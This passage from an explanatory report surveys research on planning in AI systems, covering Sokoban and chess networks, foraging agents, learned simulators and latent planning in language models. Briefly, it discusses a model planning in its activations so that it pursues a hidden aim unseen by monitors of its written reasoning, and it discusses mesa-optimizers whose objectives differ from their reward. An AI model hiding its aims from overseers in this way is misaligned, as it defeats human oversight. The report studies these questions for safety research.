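up to a maximum of 1, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% even if it solves the level. One early result shows how much prior knowledge of a game can help. Researchers wrote a harness (the software that connects a model to its environment) for one particular game, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%. In an unfamiliar game it scored 0%.

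Scores then rose quickly. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that lets a model keep notes (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. So agents can now learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games as they play, but how well they do so depends heavily on the software around the model.

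The benchmark *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some idea of how much not knowing the rules lowers performance. In one of its text-based games, Google's Gemini beat seven of eight levels when it had the rules and two of eight when it didn't, though this compares single runs of one especially hard game. In five other text games modelled on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without the rules, so the effect evidently varies a lot from game to game.

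### A perfect simulator

Because a computer can run Sokoban exactly, a network can practise as much as its trainers can afford, and the only consequence of trapping a box is a lower reward. The replica network's two billion training steps would take about 63 years at one step per second. An agent that learned to run a business by trial and error could never get that much experience, and some of its errors could not be undone.

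For Leela, the simulator also made it possible to have a teacher. Leela's developers train it on games that it plays against itself, in which a hand-written tree search chooses every move. The search concentrates on moves that the policy network rates highly and on moves that lead to positions the value head rates well. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, training then adjusts the policy network to reproduce the share of the search that each move received. If the search visited move m N(m) times, the target for that move is

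π(m) = N(m) / Σ_k N(k)

and training reduces the loss

L = −Σ_m π(m) · ln p(m)

where p(m) is the probability that the network gives to the move. The loss is lowest when p equals π.

Suppose the network at first gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%. The search tries the sacrifice a few times, finds that it leads to checkmate, and ends up devoting 600 of its 800 visits to it. The training target for that move is then 75%, and training pushes the network to assign that probability without a search. The improved network also guides later searches, which can find deeper tactics.

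Leela's look-ahead may therefore be distilled from a planner that people wrote. But the training target includes only how often the search tried each move available in the current position, not the lines it followed. The network is trained to match the search's result in 15 layers without being shown how the search reached it. It may work out part of the line, recognise patterns that usually lead to the same result, or do some of both.

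Leela shows that a network can learn some look-ahead when it is trained to agree with a planner. The Sokoban network had no planner to learn from, so it is better evidence that planning can develop from reward alone. To find out how much the planner matters, researchers could train the same chess network on game results alone and check whether similar attention heads appear.

An open-ended agent can be trained in a similar way only where something can replace the exact rules. Sandmann and colleagues point to reasoning models, which try different chains of thought and train on the ones that succeed. This works well in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for a business plan whose results take a year to appear.

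### A single reward

The Sokoban network receives a reward after every step. In chess, the only result comes at the end of the game, but Leela's value head learns to predict it from any position. In both games, success means the same thing every time. Sokoban also shows the goal on the board, and the network can build paths from the targets because a target always looks the same.

A client might ask an agent for an app that is cheap, easy to use and ready by Friday. These aims may conflict, "easy to use" is vague, and the client may change their mind after seeing a draft. Nobody scores each line of code as the agent writes it. The client can also correct or stop the agent, whereas a game has no overseer.

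Even with one clear goal, a planner has to choose what to aim for next. In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied planners that use a learned model to predict where sequences of five actions will lead, then choose the sequence that ends closest to the goal. They proved that such a planner can get stuck forever even if its predictions are exact and it always finds the best five-action sequence.

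In their construction, the agent moves along the curve (s, s²) towards a goal at s = 2. Each action increases s by at most 1/8. The squared distance to the goal is

D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

At s = −1 this distance is 18. Five full-sized actions would take the agent to s = −0.375, where the distance is about 20.5, and any smaller move also increases the distance. The planner therefore keeps the agent where it is, although 24 full-sized actions would reach the goal. A better simulator wouldn't help, because the predictions are already perfect.

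Liu and colleagues then replaced the final goal with a nearby point on a previously recorded route. This raised average success on four simulated control tasks from 9.2% to 59.8% without changing the learned model. Sokoban poses a similar problem, because the player often has to push a box away from its target before the box can reach it. The Sokoban network handles this because it builds connected routes rather than simply choosing pushes that bring a box closer.

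### ForageWorld

ForageWorld is a simulated survival game that relaxes some of these conditions. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents by model-free reinforcement learning in arenas of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena. It drinks from lakes and eats cows, which wander around certain patches and become scarce as it eats them. Predators chase it when they see it. It also has to sleep, and it can't move while asleep. Every episode takes place in a new arena, so the agent cannot rely on a memorised map.

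The reward depends on four bodily needs:

R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

Each sign is 1 if the level is above 5, which is half the maximum, and −1 if it is below. An agent with all four levels above half earns 0.5 per step, an agent with one below earns 0.3, and an agent with all four below loses 0.3. (The paper says that the reward is positive only when all four are above half, but this doesn't match its formula.)

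The agent in ForageWorld has to balance several needs, but the reward formula gives each a fixed weight and combines them into a single reward. The rules are also fixed, and the simulator is exact and fast enough for three billion training steps. ForageWorld differs from Sokoban mainly in that the agent can't see the whole environment and has needs that compete for its time.

The main network has about 6.5 million parameters and a recurrent layer of 512 units, which serves as its memory. In some experiments it was also trained to report its current position relative to its starting point.

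Trained agents began each episode by exploring in loops that started from the centre and gradually covered most of the arena. They then returned directly to food patches they had found earlier. This depended on memory, since agents without a recurrent layer often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Across 7,978 choices of which patch to return to, five agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid patches where they had met predators.

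To look for planning, the researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from the 512 numbers in its memory. They fitted the decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, and a single decoder worked across many arenas. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the agent plans.

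### Plan or habit?

An agent's future position can be predictable even if the agent has no plan. For example, an agent near the eastern edge of the arena will probably be further west 100 steps later, because it can't go much further east and often returns to the centre. A decoder that could read only the agent's present position would therefore predict its future position better than chance.

The second training task strengthens this objection. When the researchers removed that task, decoding fell to chance for both past and future positions, so in this experiment, unlike in Sokoban, reward alone didn't produce the evidence of planning. The agents still moved in much the same way, although they did worse in large arenas. The task requires only the present position, so it doesn't directly train the network to plan, but it does train the network to store information from which a decoder could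 guess the near future.

The researchers based chance level on the agent's average displacement. A tougher baseline would be a decoder given the agent's current position, last few moves and bodily needs, but not its memory. If the network's memory predicted the future much better than this baseline, habit would be a less convincing explanation.

Even then, only a causal intervention would show that the agent uses the information. Researchers could edit the memory so that the decoder outputs a different destination, then see whether the agent goes there. The paper reports no such test. This is a serious gap, because Taufeeque and colleagues could predict the Sokoban player's path with a probe, but editing what the probe read seldom redirected the player.

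*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which studies foraging agents that do have a learned transition model, lists flexibility as one element of planning for the future. Researchers could also test for flexibility in behaviour by blocking an agent's usual route to a patch after it had learned the way. An agent that planned should find a good detour quickly, while one that followed a habit might keep running into the obstacle.

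In a later article, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple heuristic. They regard the decoding results as a strong indicator of planning, and suggest that agents plan in ForageWorld because it is useful rather than because the task requires it. The evidence for memory is good, but the evidence for look-ahead is much weaker than in Sokoban or chess, because nobody has shown that the agent uses a representation of its future positions to choose its next move.

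### Planning with learned simulators

Other researchers have built planning into their agents and tried to have them learn the simulator it needs. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned its transition model from its own games, so its search didn't need hand-written rules. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents it alongside Dreamer, a family of agents that use a learned model mainly for practice. They train on sequences of events that the model generates, then act without searching. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as moving the computation for planning into training. Leela's training does something similar, but Leela also searches when it plays, using the exact rules of chess.

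This approach has also worked in Minecraft, where each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world and an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the first agent to learn to do this from scratch without human examples, after up to 100 million steps in the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds without playing the game during training. It built a simulator from recordings of play and practised inside that. An agent can therefore practise without the exact game, though Dreamer 4 still needed many recordings of a game whose rules didn't change.

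Developers are also building simulators of the real world. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo introduced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It can generate situations Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. But Waymo published no benchmark results, according to The Decoder's article *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Accuracy is especially hard to check for events nobody has recorded, and an agent that practises on wrong predictions may learn the wrong response.

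Genie 4 followed in October 2026. *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* (The Indian Express) reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. In one experiment, a Gemini model divided robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* (The Free Press Journal) adds that details can still drift in longer simulations. Two minutes may be enough to rehearse picking up a cup, but it is very short for an agent whose task lasts for days.

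A single model can also both propose actions and predict their results. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes one such system, Agima, which generates images of what its proposed actions would lead to. In a Sokoban example, it compares possible moves and rejects one that would make the level unsolvable. The Sokoban network also avoids such moves, but researchers had to study its activations and weights to work out how, whereas Agima's predictions are images that anyone can look at.

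### An agent that writes its own simulator

An unfamiliar game may have no recordings to learn from. In *Twin*, Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a simulator while it played ARC-AGI-3. The simulator is a Python program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action. At the start of a game, it predicts that nothing ever changes. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the model can't act again until it has corrected the program to reproduce the result of every move so far.

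Once the program passes this check, an ordinary search uses it to look up to eight moves ahead for the shortest route to the goal. The agent carries out the route one move at a time and stops if the real game does something unexpected. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cleared 179 of 183 levels, and it used fewer actions than first-time human players on 158 of them. Without the cycle of checking, exploring and planning, the same model cleared 148 levels. Skoutnev and colleagues note that some agents in a rival system called PRO-LONG have written simulators of this kind unprompted.

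Finding the goal was harder than learning the rules. Every action shows whether the program predicts the game correctly, but only completing a level shows what counts as winning. Twin therefore searches its simulator for reachable states that look like progress, such as one where a colour disappears, and writes a tentative goal based on the best candidate. If it reaches that state and the level doesn't end, it rules the state out. Its first guess was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared.

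The table compares these agents with the narrow planners. None of them has to work out a vague or changing objective.

| System | How it gets the rules | How it practises | What defines success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Learns them during training | In the exact game | A fixed reward at every step |
| Leela's policy network | Learns from games and searches that use the exact rules | In the exact game, with a search as teacher | The result of the game |
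| ForageWorld agent | Learns them during training | In the exact game | Four needs combined in a fixed reward |
| Dreamer 4 in Minecraft | Learns a simulator from recordings | In the learned simulator | A task that the researchers chose |
| Twin | Writes a program while playing | Tests routes in that program | A hidden goal that the game confirms |

Twin's method works because the games are small. Skoutnev and colleagues acknowledge that it also assumes a mostly predictable world that a program can describe. A negotiation doesn't fit this assumption, since the same offer may get different replies on different days. The agent would need a model that gives probabilities, and reproducing every past event would be the wrong test of such a model. A few observations could also be consistent with many such models.

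Fixed rules and a perfect simulator mainly affect how a system learns to plan. Fixed rules let training store a transition model in the weights, and exact simulation lets the system practice and, in Leela's case, also supplies the teacher. Engineers have found partial substitutes for both, so an agent can plan without them, at least in settings that it can model well. But its planning may then have a quite different internal structure. The Sokoban network combines its model of the game and its planning in the same kernels, while Twin keeps its model in a program and uses ordinary software for the search.

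The single reward mainly affects what a system plans for. It also helps with learning, because frequent and consistent feedback makes good plans easier to recognise. A better simulator can only predict what would happen, so an agent with conflicting or vague instructions would still have to decide which outcome to aim for. In Sokoban and chess, the goal is fixed before training begins, so their planners offer little evidence about how an open-ended agent would make that decision.

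## Do language-model agents plan in a similar way?

Language-model agents can now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person several working days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Success rates in a company's daily work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. How agents plan these long tasks, and whether they do it the way the Sokoban and chess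 networks do, is still an open question.

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, and it could hold a plan in its activations as a game network does. A reasoning model can also plan in writing, by listing possible actions and their consequences before it answers. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so later passes can build on the plan and extend it far beyond what the layers would allow in a single pass.

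Game networks have no such text, so the closest comparison is with planning inside a language model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning and consider it a possible safety risk, because a model that planned this way could pursue a hidden aim without alerting people who monitor its written reasoning.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from rhyming couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activation that each stand for one concept, and found that a "rabbit" feature was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second.

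When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they instead added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme, and the model chose different words earlier in the line so that the ending made sense.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) bases its definition of latent planning on this result. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a word causes it to write that word later. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for that word. Latent planning requires both. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it writes "Austin" after "is". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it hasn't planned backward.

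The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest task required planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after that is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. When the researchers removed the features for the planned word, models got "an" wrong more often. When they multiplied those features by five in cases that models had failed, performance improved greatly, even for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the usual choice and needs no planning.

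When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the "accountant" feature while freezing the model's other features, it raised the probability of "an" much less than when the other features could change. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an".

Couplets were harder. The 14-billion model found a perfect rhyme for about 60% of first lines, but with little preparation, and it showed no sign of a planned ending when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect this position made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

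The researchers replaced that sound with one from another couplet, and the larger models then matched the new sound about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original, and had the model complete each while they still steered it towards the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the new wording had not prepared for the new ending any better than the old wording had. The main exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", where the larger models sometimes seemed to set up the final word.

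### Do larger models plan further?

Scale helped within the Qwen-3 family, but the results across families are less simple. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In each family, the largest model held clearly more information about the rhyme at the line break than at the start of the second line. In ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

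To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line match the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the probes could read the rhyme there. Those models take the sound from the rhyming word itself each time they use it. Gemma also does this in its early layers, but from around layer 30 it takes the sound from the line break instead. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the rhyming word to the line break. Copying only what these heads pass produced the other rhyme in 57% of samples.

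The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%). Size can't fully explain which models use the line break, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model does. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between smaller models. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break after the first line but not after the second, where the model no longer needs it. The matching feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to line breaks. The model family therefore seems to matter too, perhaps because of differences in design or training.

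Ma and Rui measured only whether the second line rhymed as intended. A model would pass this test if it had encoded the required sound but had not chosen a word or prepared for it. Among these experiments, only the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a model choosing an ending several words ahead and fitting the rest of the line to it.

### A rhyme compared with a box's route

The table compares the couplet experiments with what researchers found in the Sokoban network.

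| | Sokoban network | Language models writing couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Probes predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead on hard levels | About eight tokens |
| What the plan contains | A direction for each square along the route | The final word, or only its sound |
| Result of editing the plan | A box's push changed as intended in 49% of attempts | The line took the new rhyme in about 40% of cases (larger Qwen-3 models) and up to 63% (Gemma-3-27B) |

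The success rates aren't directly comparable, because a box can go in three other directions while a line could end in many different sounds. But the tests are of the same kind. In both, researchers chose a new plan in advance and the network often carried it out.

The plans differ most in content. The Sokoban network stores the intermediate steps and can compare routes before the player moves. A language model writing a couplet seems to store the word that will end the line, and it works out the words before it as it reaches them. Nobody has found a counterpart in language models to the kernels that extend a path square by square. Such a counterpart is unlikely, because word order in a sentence doesn't follow a rule as uniform as the effect of a push in Sokoban.

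Training may also put less pressure on language models to plan. In the first stage, a model predicts the next word of text that people have already written. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability, training penalises the error and then supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A Sokoban player, by contrast, has to play on after a bad push. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its earlier choices. Developers now train agents extensively in this way, so latent planning in current agents may be stronger than in the models above, but none of these experiments examined a frontier model from 2026.

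### Search trees in written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to study, because researchers can read the alternatives a model considers. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose the game partly because it is unlikely to appear much in the models' training data, so the models can rely less on memory than in chess.

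Every pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, show only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 full reasoning traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. If a model considered a move, then its opponent's reply, then its own answer, the tree contained a branch three moves deep. To check the method, a person converted 140 traces by hand. The person's tree was identical to GPT-5's in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by a single move.

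The models looked ahead much less than people do. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's turn as one move, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research on the same game estimated that people look four to six moves ahead, and further as their skill increases. That research inferred depth by fitting a computational model to people's choices, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

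Models with larger search trees won more often. This was also true of a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, at two reasoning-effort settings, so the additional reasoning probably caused the improvement. The important factor was breadth, the number of different first moves a model considered. Once the researchers controlled for it, depth no longer predicted how often a model won. However, this comparison involves only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so it could easily miss a modest benefit from depth.

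### Do the deeper moves affect the choice?

A model might write down a long line of play and then ignore it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each choice from its search tree. They used a formula h that scores a position by its lines of two, three and four pieces and by how central the pieces are. For a position s that has further moves below it in the tree, the value is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(best next position)

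where "best" means best for whichever player is about to move, and a position at the end of a branch simply has the value h(s). The number γ sets how much the deeper moves count. At γ = 1 the formula becomes minimax, which judges a move entirely by where its line of play ends. At γ = 0 it is what the researchers call a myopic rule, which looks only at the position immediately after the move.

For example, suppose move A leads to a position that scores 3, but the trace also notes a reply that brings the score down to −5. Move B leads to a position that scores 1, and the trace stops there. The value of A is 3(1 − γ) − 5γ = 3 − 8γ, so a player prefers A if γ is below 0.25 and B if it is higher. (These scores are invented to show how the formula works.)

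When the researchers fitted γ to the models' choices, it was close to zero for every model. The myopic rule also predicted every model's choices better than minimax did. In the turns where the two rules disagreed and one of them was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. In the earlier research, minimax had predicted people's moves better than the myopic rule did.

Despite its name, the myopic rule takes some account of what could happen on the next turn, because its formula counts an opponent's three in a row with an open end as a threat. Minimax is also at a disadvantage, because a trace usually mentions only a few of the possible replies, and the best line among those few may be a poor guide to a move's value. The models may also judge distant positions by something other than the researchers' formula. The result is evidence against the idea that these models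 systematically work backward from the ends of the lines they write, but they could still use those lines in other ways.

The researchers got more direct evidence by editing traces from three models. They first had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph by the move it discussed and how many moves ahead it went. They then deleted some paragraphs, gave the edited trace back to the model that wrote it, and had that model choose again. Deleting only the paragraphs that state the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows the results of deleting more.

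| Deleted in addition to the final decision | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the most discussed alternative | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| The chosen move's paragraphs, except those that look one move ahead | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice of move, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed that choice. But the paragraphs that look only one move ahead were nearly enough to preserve the choice. When the researchers also restored the deeper paragraphs, the figures fell only slightly, to between 2.1% and 2.4% for two of the models and 3.7% for the other.

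This test shows that the models hardly needed the deeper text when they chose a move, but that text could still have affected their earlier reasoning. A model might follow a line for several moves, find that it wins, and then write that the first move looks strong. If that assessment stayed in the trace, deleting the analysis behind it would change little. Researchers could check this by deleting the deeper analysis as soon as the model writes it, then letting the model finish its reasoning.

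It is unclear whether the finding applies to current agents. All the models that played date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers couldn't see the full traces of 13 models, including some of the strongest. A more capable model might make better use of the deeper lines it searches, or search further only when a position requires it.

### Values that agents represent but don't act on

The four-in-a-row models wrote down information but then made little use of it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents' activations in *Represented but Not Used*, a study of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B. Their finding also resembles the chess network that finds winning moves and then overrides them.

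One task was to cross a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. The agent saw only the four cells next to it, but its input also included what it had seen so far. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13% of maps, and on 81% it went back and forth between the same cells at some point. The other two models reached the goal on 55% and 58% of maps.

For each possible step a from a situation s, the researchers defined the value

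V(s, a) = −d(s_a, g)

where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal g from the cell that the step leads to, given the obstacles the agent has already found. They trained probes to read these values from the agent's activations. At 34% to 58% of decision points, depending on the model, the probe identified the best step but the agent chose a worse one. The reverse happened at no more than 1.8%.

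The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. WebShop has no map that gives the right answer, so the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the agent continue 40 times from that point and averaging its final rewards. In comparisons between products, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, and the reverse was true in 8% to 13%.

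As in Sokoban, a probe may work out an answer that the network never computed. Luo and colleagues compared their grid probe with a rule that picks the step ending nearest the goal, counted in rows and columns. The probe also did well where an obstacle made this rule fail, so it uses more than the distance to the goal. A stricter check would compare the probe with one on a network with random parameters, as in the chess study.

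Their interventions suggest that the agents don't choose by the quantity that the probe reads. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had little consistent effect on what the agents did, whereas in Sokoban the same kind of edit often redirected the box. The researchers therefore looked for a better direction. They compared the activations in pairs of situations, such as the same map with one cell blocked or free, and fitted a matrix B so that

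Δh ≈ B · Δv

where Δv is the difference in the values of the actions and Δh is the difference in the activations. Adding B · δv to the activations, with δv chosen to favour the better action, changed the agents' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers.

When a probe picked the better action and this method pushed the agent towards it, the success rate on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. The average reward in WebShop also rose, most for the larger Qwen model, from 0.358 to 0.452. Part of the improvement comes from outside the agent, because the researchers trained the probe on correct values and, on the grid, replaced impossible steps with the best possible ones. Still, the agents had enough information to choose better actions than they did.

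### Is step-by-step reasoning a kind of planning?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that reasoning one step at a time can't amount to planning. They describe a reasoning agent as one that scores each available action by how promising it looks, takes the highest-scoring one, and repeats this at the next step. They prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly, because whenever it scores action a above action b, there is a possible environment where a leads to no reward and b leads to an arbitrarily large one. Keeping several partial plans doesn't help if the agent still ranks them by the same immediate scores, because it may discard the best plan at the first step.

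They tested this on questions whose answers lie several links away in a database of facts. Some first steps were traps that looked best at first but led away from the answer. An agent that took one step at a time chose the trap in 55.6% of cases and recovered from its first error only 5.4% of the time. With a planner called FLARE, it chose the trap in 17.8% of cases and recovered 29.7% of the time. FLARE simulates several sequences of about three steps, has a language model compare their outcomes, and uses the comparison to choose only the next step before planning again. On the hardest set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%.

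The experiments show that adding look-ahead helps, but the broader claim depends on the definition. A reasoning model doesn't have to score one action at a time, since it can write out what would follow from each action and use that to choose. Whether it does so depends on the model. One result from the same paper supports this possibility. On simulated household tasks such as finding and moving objects, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without an added planner. The database experiments also used older models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

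FLARE resembles the tree search that Leela's developers wrote around its network. An agent can therefore plan well because of the software around its model, even if the model itself looks only one step ahead. Researchers describing how an agent plans have to specify whether they mean the model or the whole system.

### Long tasks without long plans

Newer models may be able to complete 27-hour tasks because they plan better than the agents that look less than two moves ahead in a board game. But a long task may also need less foresight than its length suggests. A programmer can write some code, run the tests, read the error and try again. They can choose each step after seeing the last result, and they usually lose only the time it takes to undo a bad one. A Sokoban player has to foresee a bad push because it can't always be undone.

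If agents succeed largely because they get quick feedback, they should do worse on tasks where they don't quickly learn of their mistakes. METR's results fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these tasks require judgement as well as foresight, so the results don't show that poor planning is the cause. A better test would give agents long tasks with equally clear goals and vary only whether they could undo their mistakes.

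A time horizon is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead an agent looks. Two agents could finish the same 27-hour task, one by following a detailed plan and the other by correcting itself hundreds of times. They would behave very differently in a task where the first serious mistake could not be undone.

### Does practice on games carry over?

Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that language models don't learn planning as one general skill. The same model could plan for "an accountant" but not for the end of a couplet, and it used different circuits for the two tasks. Hanna and Ameisen think a model learns to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those that are common and reduce its training error the most. If so, training a language model on Sokoban might improve its play without making it much better at planning elsewhere.

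Yet training on games can raise scores on other tasks. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters played Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards, against itself. Its scores rose by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning, although this training included no mathematics problems. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a single game also improved a language model's results in unfamiliar games and in planning tasks outside games.

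These gains may not come from better planning. Kuhn poker lasts only a few moves and rewards players for working through cases and weighing probabilities, skills that are also useful in mathematics. A model may also learn more general habits, such as checking its answer or keeping to the required format. Chen and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations. Researchers could extract search trees from a model's reasoning on a task outside games, before and after training on a game, and repeat the deletion test on both sets of traces. If the model had learned to plan, its deeper lines should affect its choices more after training.

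## Does a game planner have a goal of its own?

Planning is a safety concern mainly because a model might plan towards something its developers did not intend. The Sokoban network seems an unlikely example, since training rewarded it for finishing levels and it finishes nearly all ordinary ones. Yet in their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it chooses between routes by a standard that differs from its reward. They conclude that it is an "agentic" mesa-optimizer, meaning one that acts in an environment. (Other researchers had argued that transformers carry out a kind of regression internally as they read their input, which is optimization but does not involve acting.)

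### The missing step cost

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels' activations to a Q function, which estimates how much future reward a player can expect after a given action in a given state. A high activation for "right" on a box's square makes the network push the box right from there, as a high Q value would. The network also spreads positive values from targets and negative values from obstacles along a path, much as a planning program passes information about a reward back to the moves that lead to it.

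A true Q function for this game would also depend on distance. Suppose the last box can reach its target in 7 pushes by one route and 13 by another. If we ignore the player's walking, the longer route loses 0.6 more points to step penalties, and the 3% discount per step lowers the value of the 11-point finishing reward by about another 1.5 points. The path activations reflect neither the penalties nor the discount. The network usually takes short routes only because it extends every path at about the same speed, so a short path tends to connect first and then suppresses the alternatives.

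To test this explanation, the researchers built a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and wrote nearly complete versions of both into the network's starting state. When each route lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one, which connected with a higher activation. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter one.

The researchers call the difference between the network's values and its reward benign. The difference is also weak evidence that the network has a goal of its own, because a planner that aimed at the reward but estimated distance crudely would make the same mistake. Stronger evidence would be that the network represents the extra length and still takes the longer route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network's separate prediction of future reward depends on how many squares are active in the path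 channels. If they are right, the network computes something related to the step penalty but does not use it to choose routes.

The mechanism that picks between routes formed within about the first 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Further training strengthened it but did not make it account for the step cost, presumably because the first route to connect on a small board is almost always the shortest.

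### What counts as an explicit objective?

Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that best fits a system's behaviour its behavioural objective. Even the bottle cap they use as an example has one in a trivial sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. A mesa-optimizer also has to represent its objective explicitly, so whether the Sokoban network counts as one depends on what "explicitly" means.

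In a loose sense, a network represents an objective explicitly if it scores each candidate and picks the one with the highest score. The Sokoban network roughly meets this condition. Researchers can read the scores in its channels, and changing those scores changes the route.

On a strict reading, the objective has to be separate from the planning procedure, so that someone could replace it and leave the procedure intact. The search algorithm A* has this structure. It decides which position n to examine next by the sum

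f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the length of the path so far and h is an estimate of the distance that remains. A programmer who wanted the cheapest route instead of the shortest could replace distances with prices and keep the rest of the program. The Sokoban network has no known part that someone could replace in this way. Its preferences are spread across the kernels that start, extend and stop paths, and the same activations serve as the plan and as the score.

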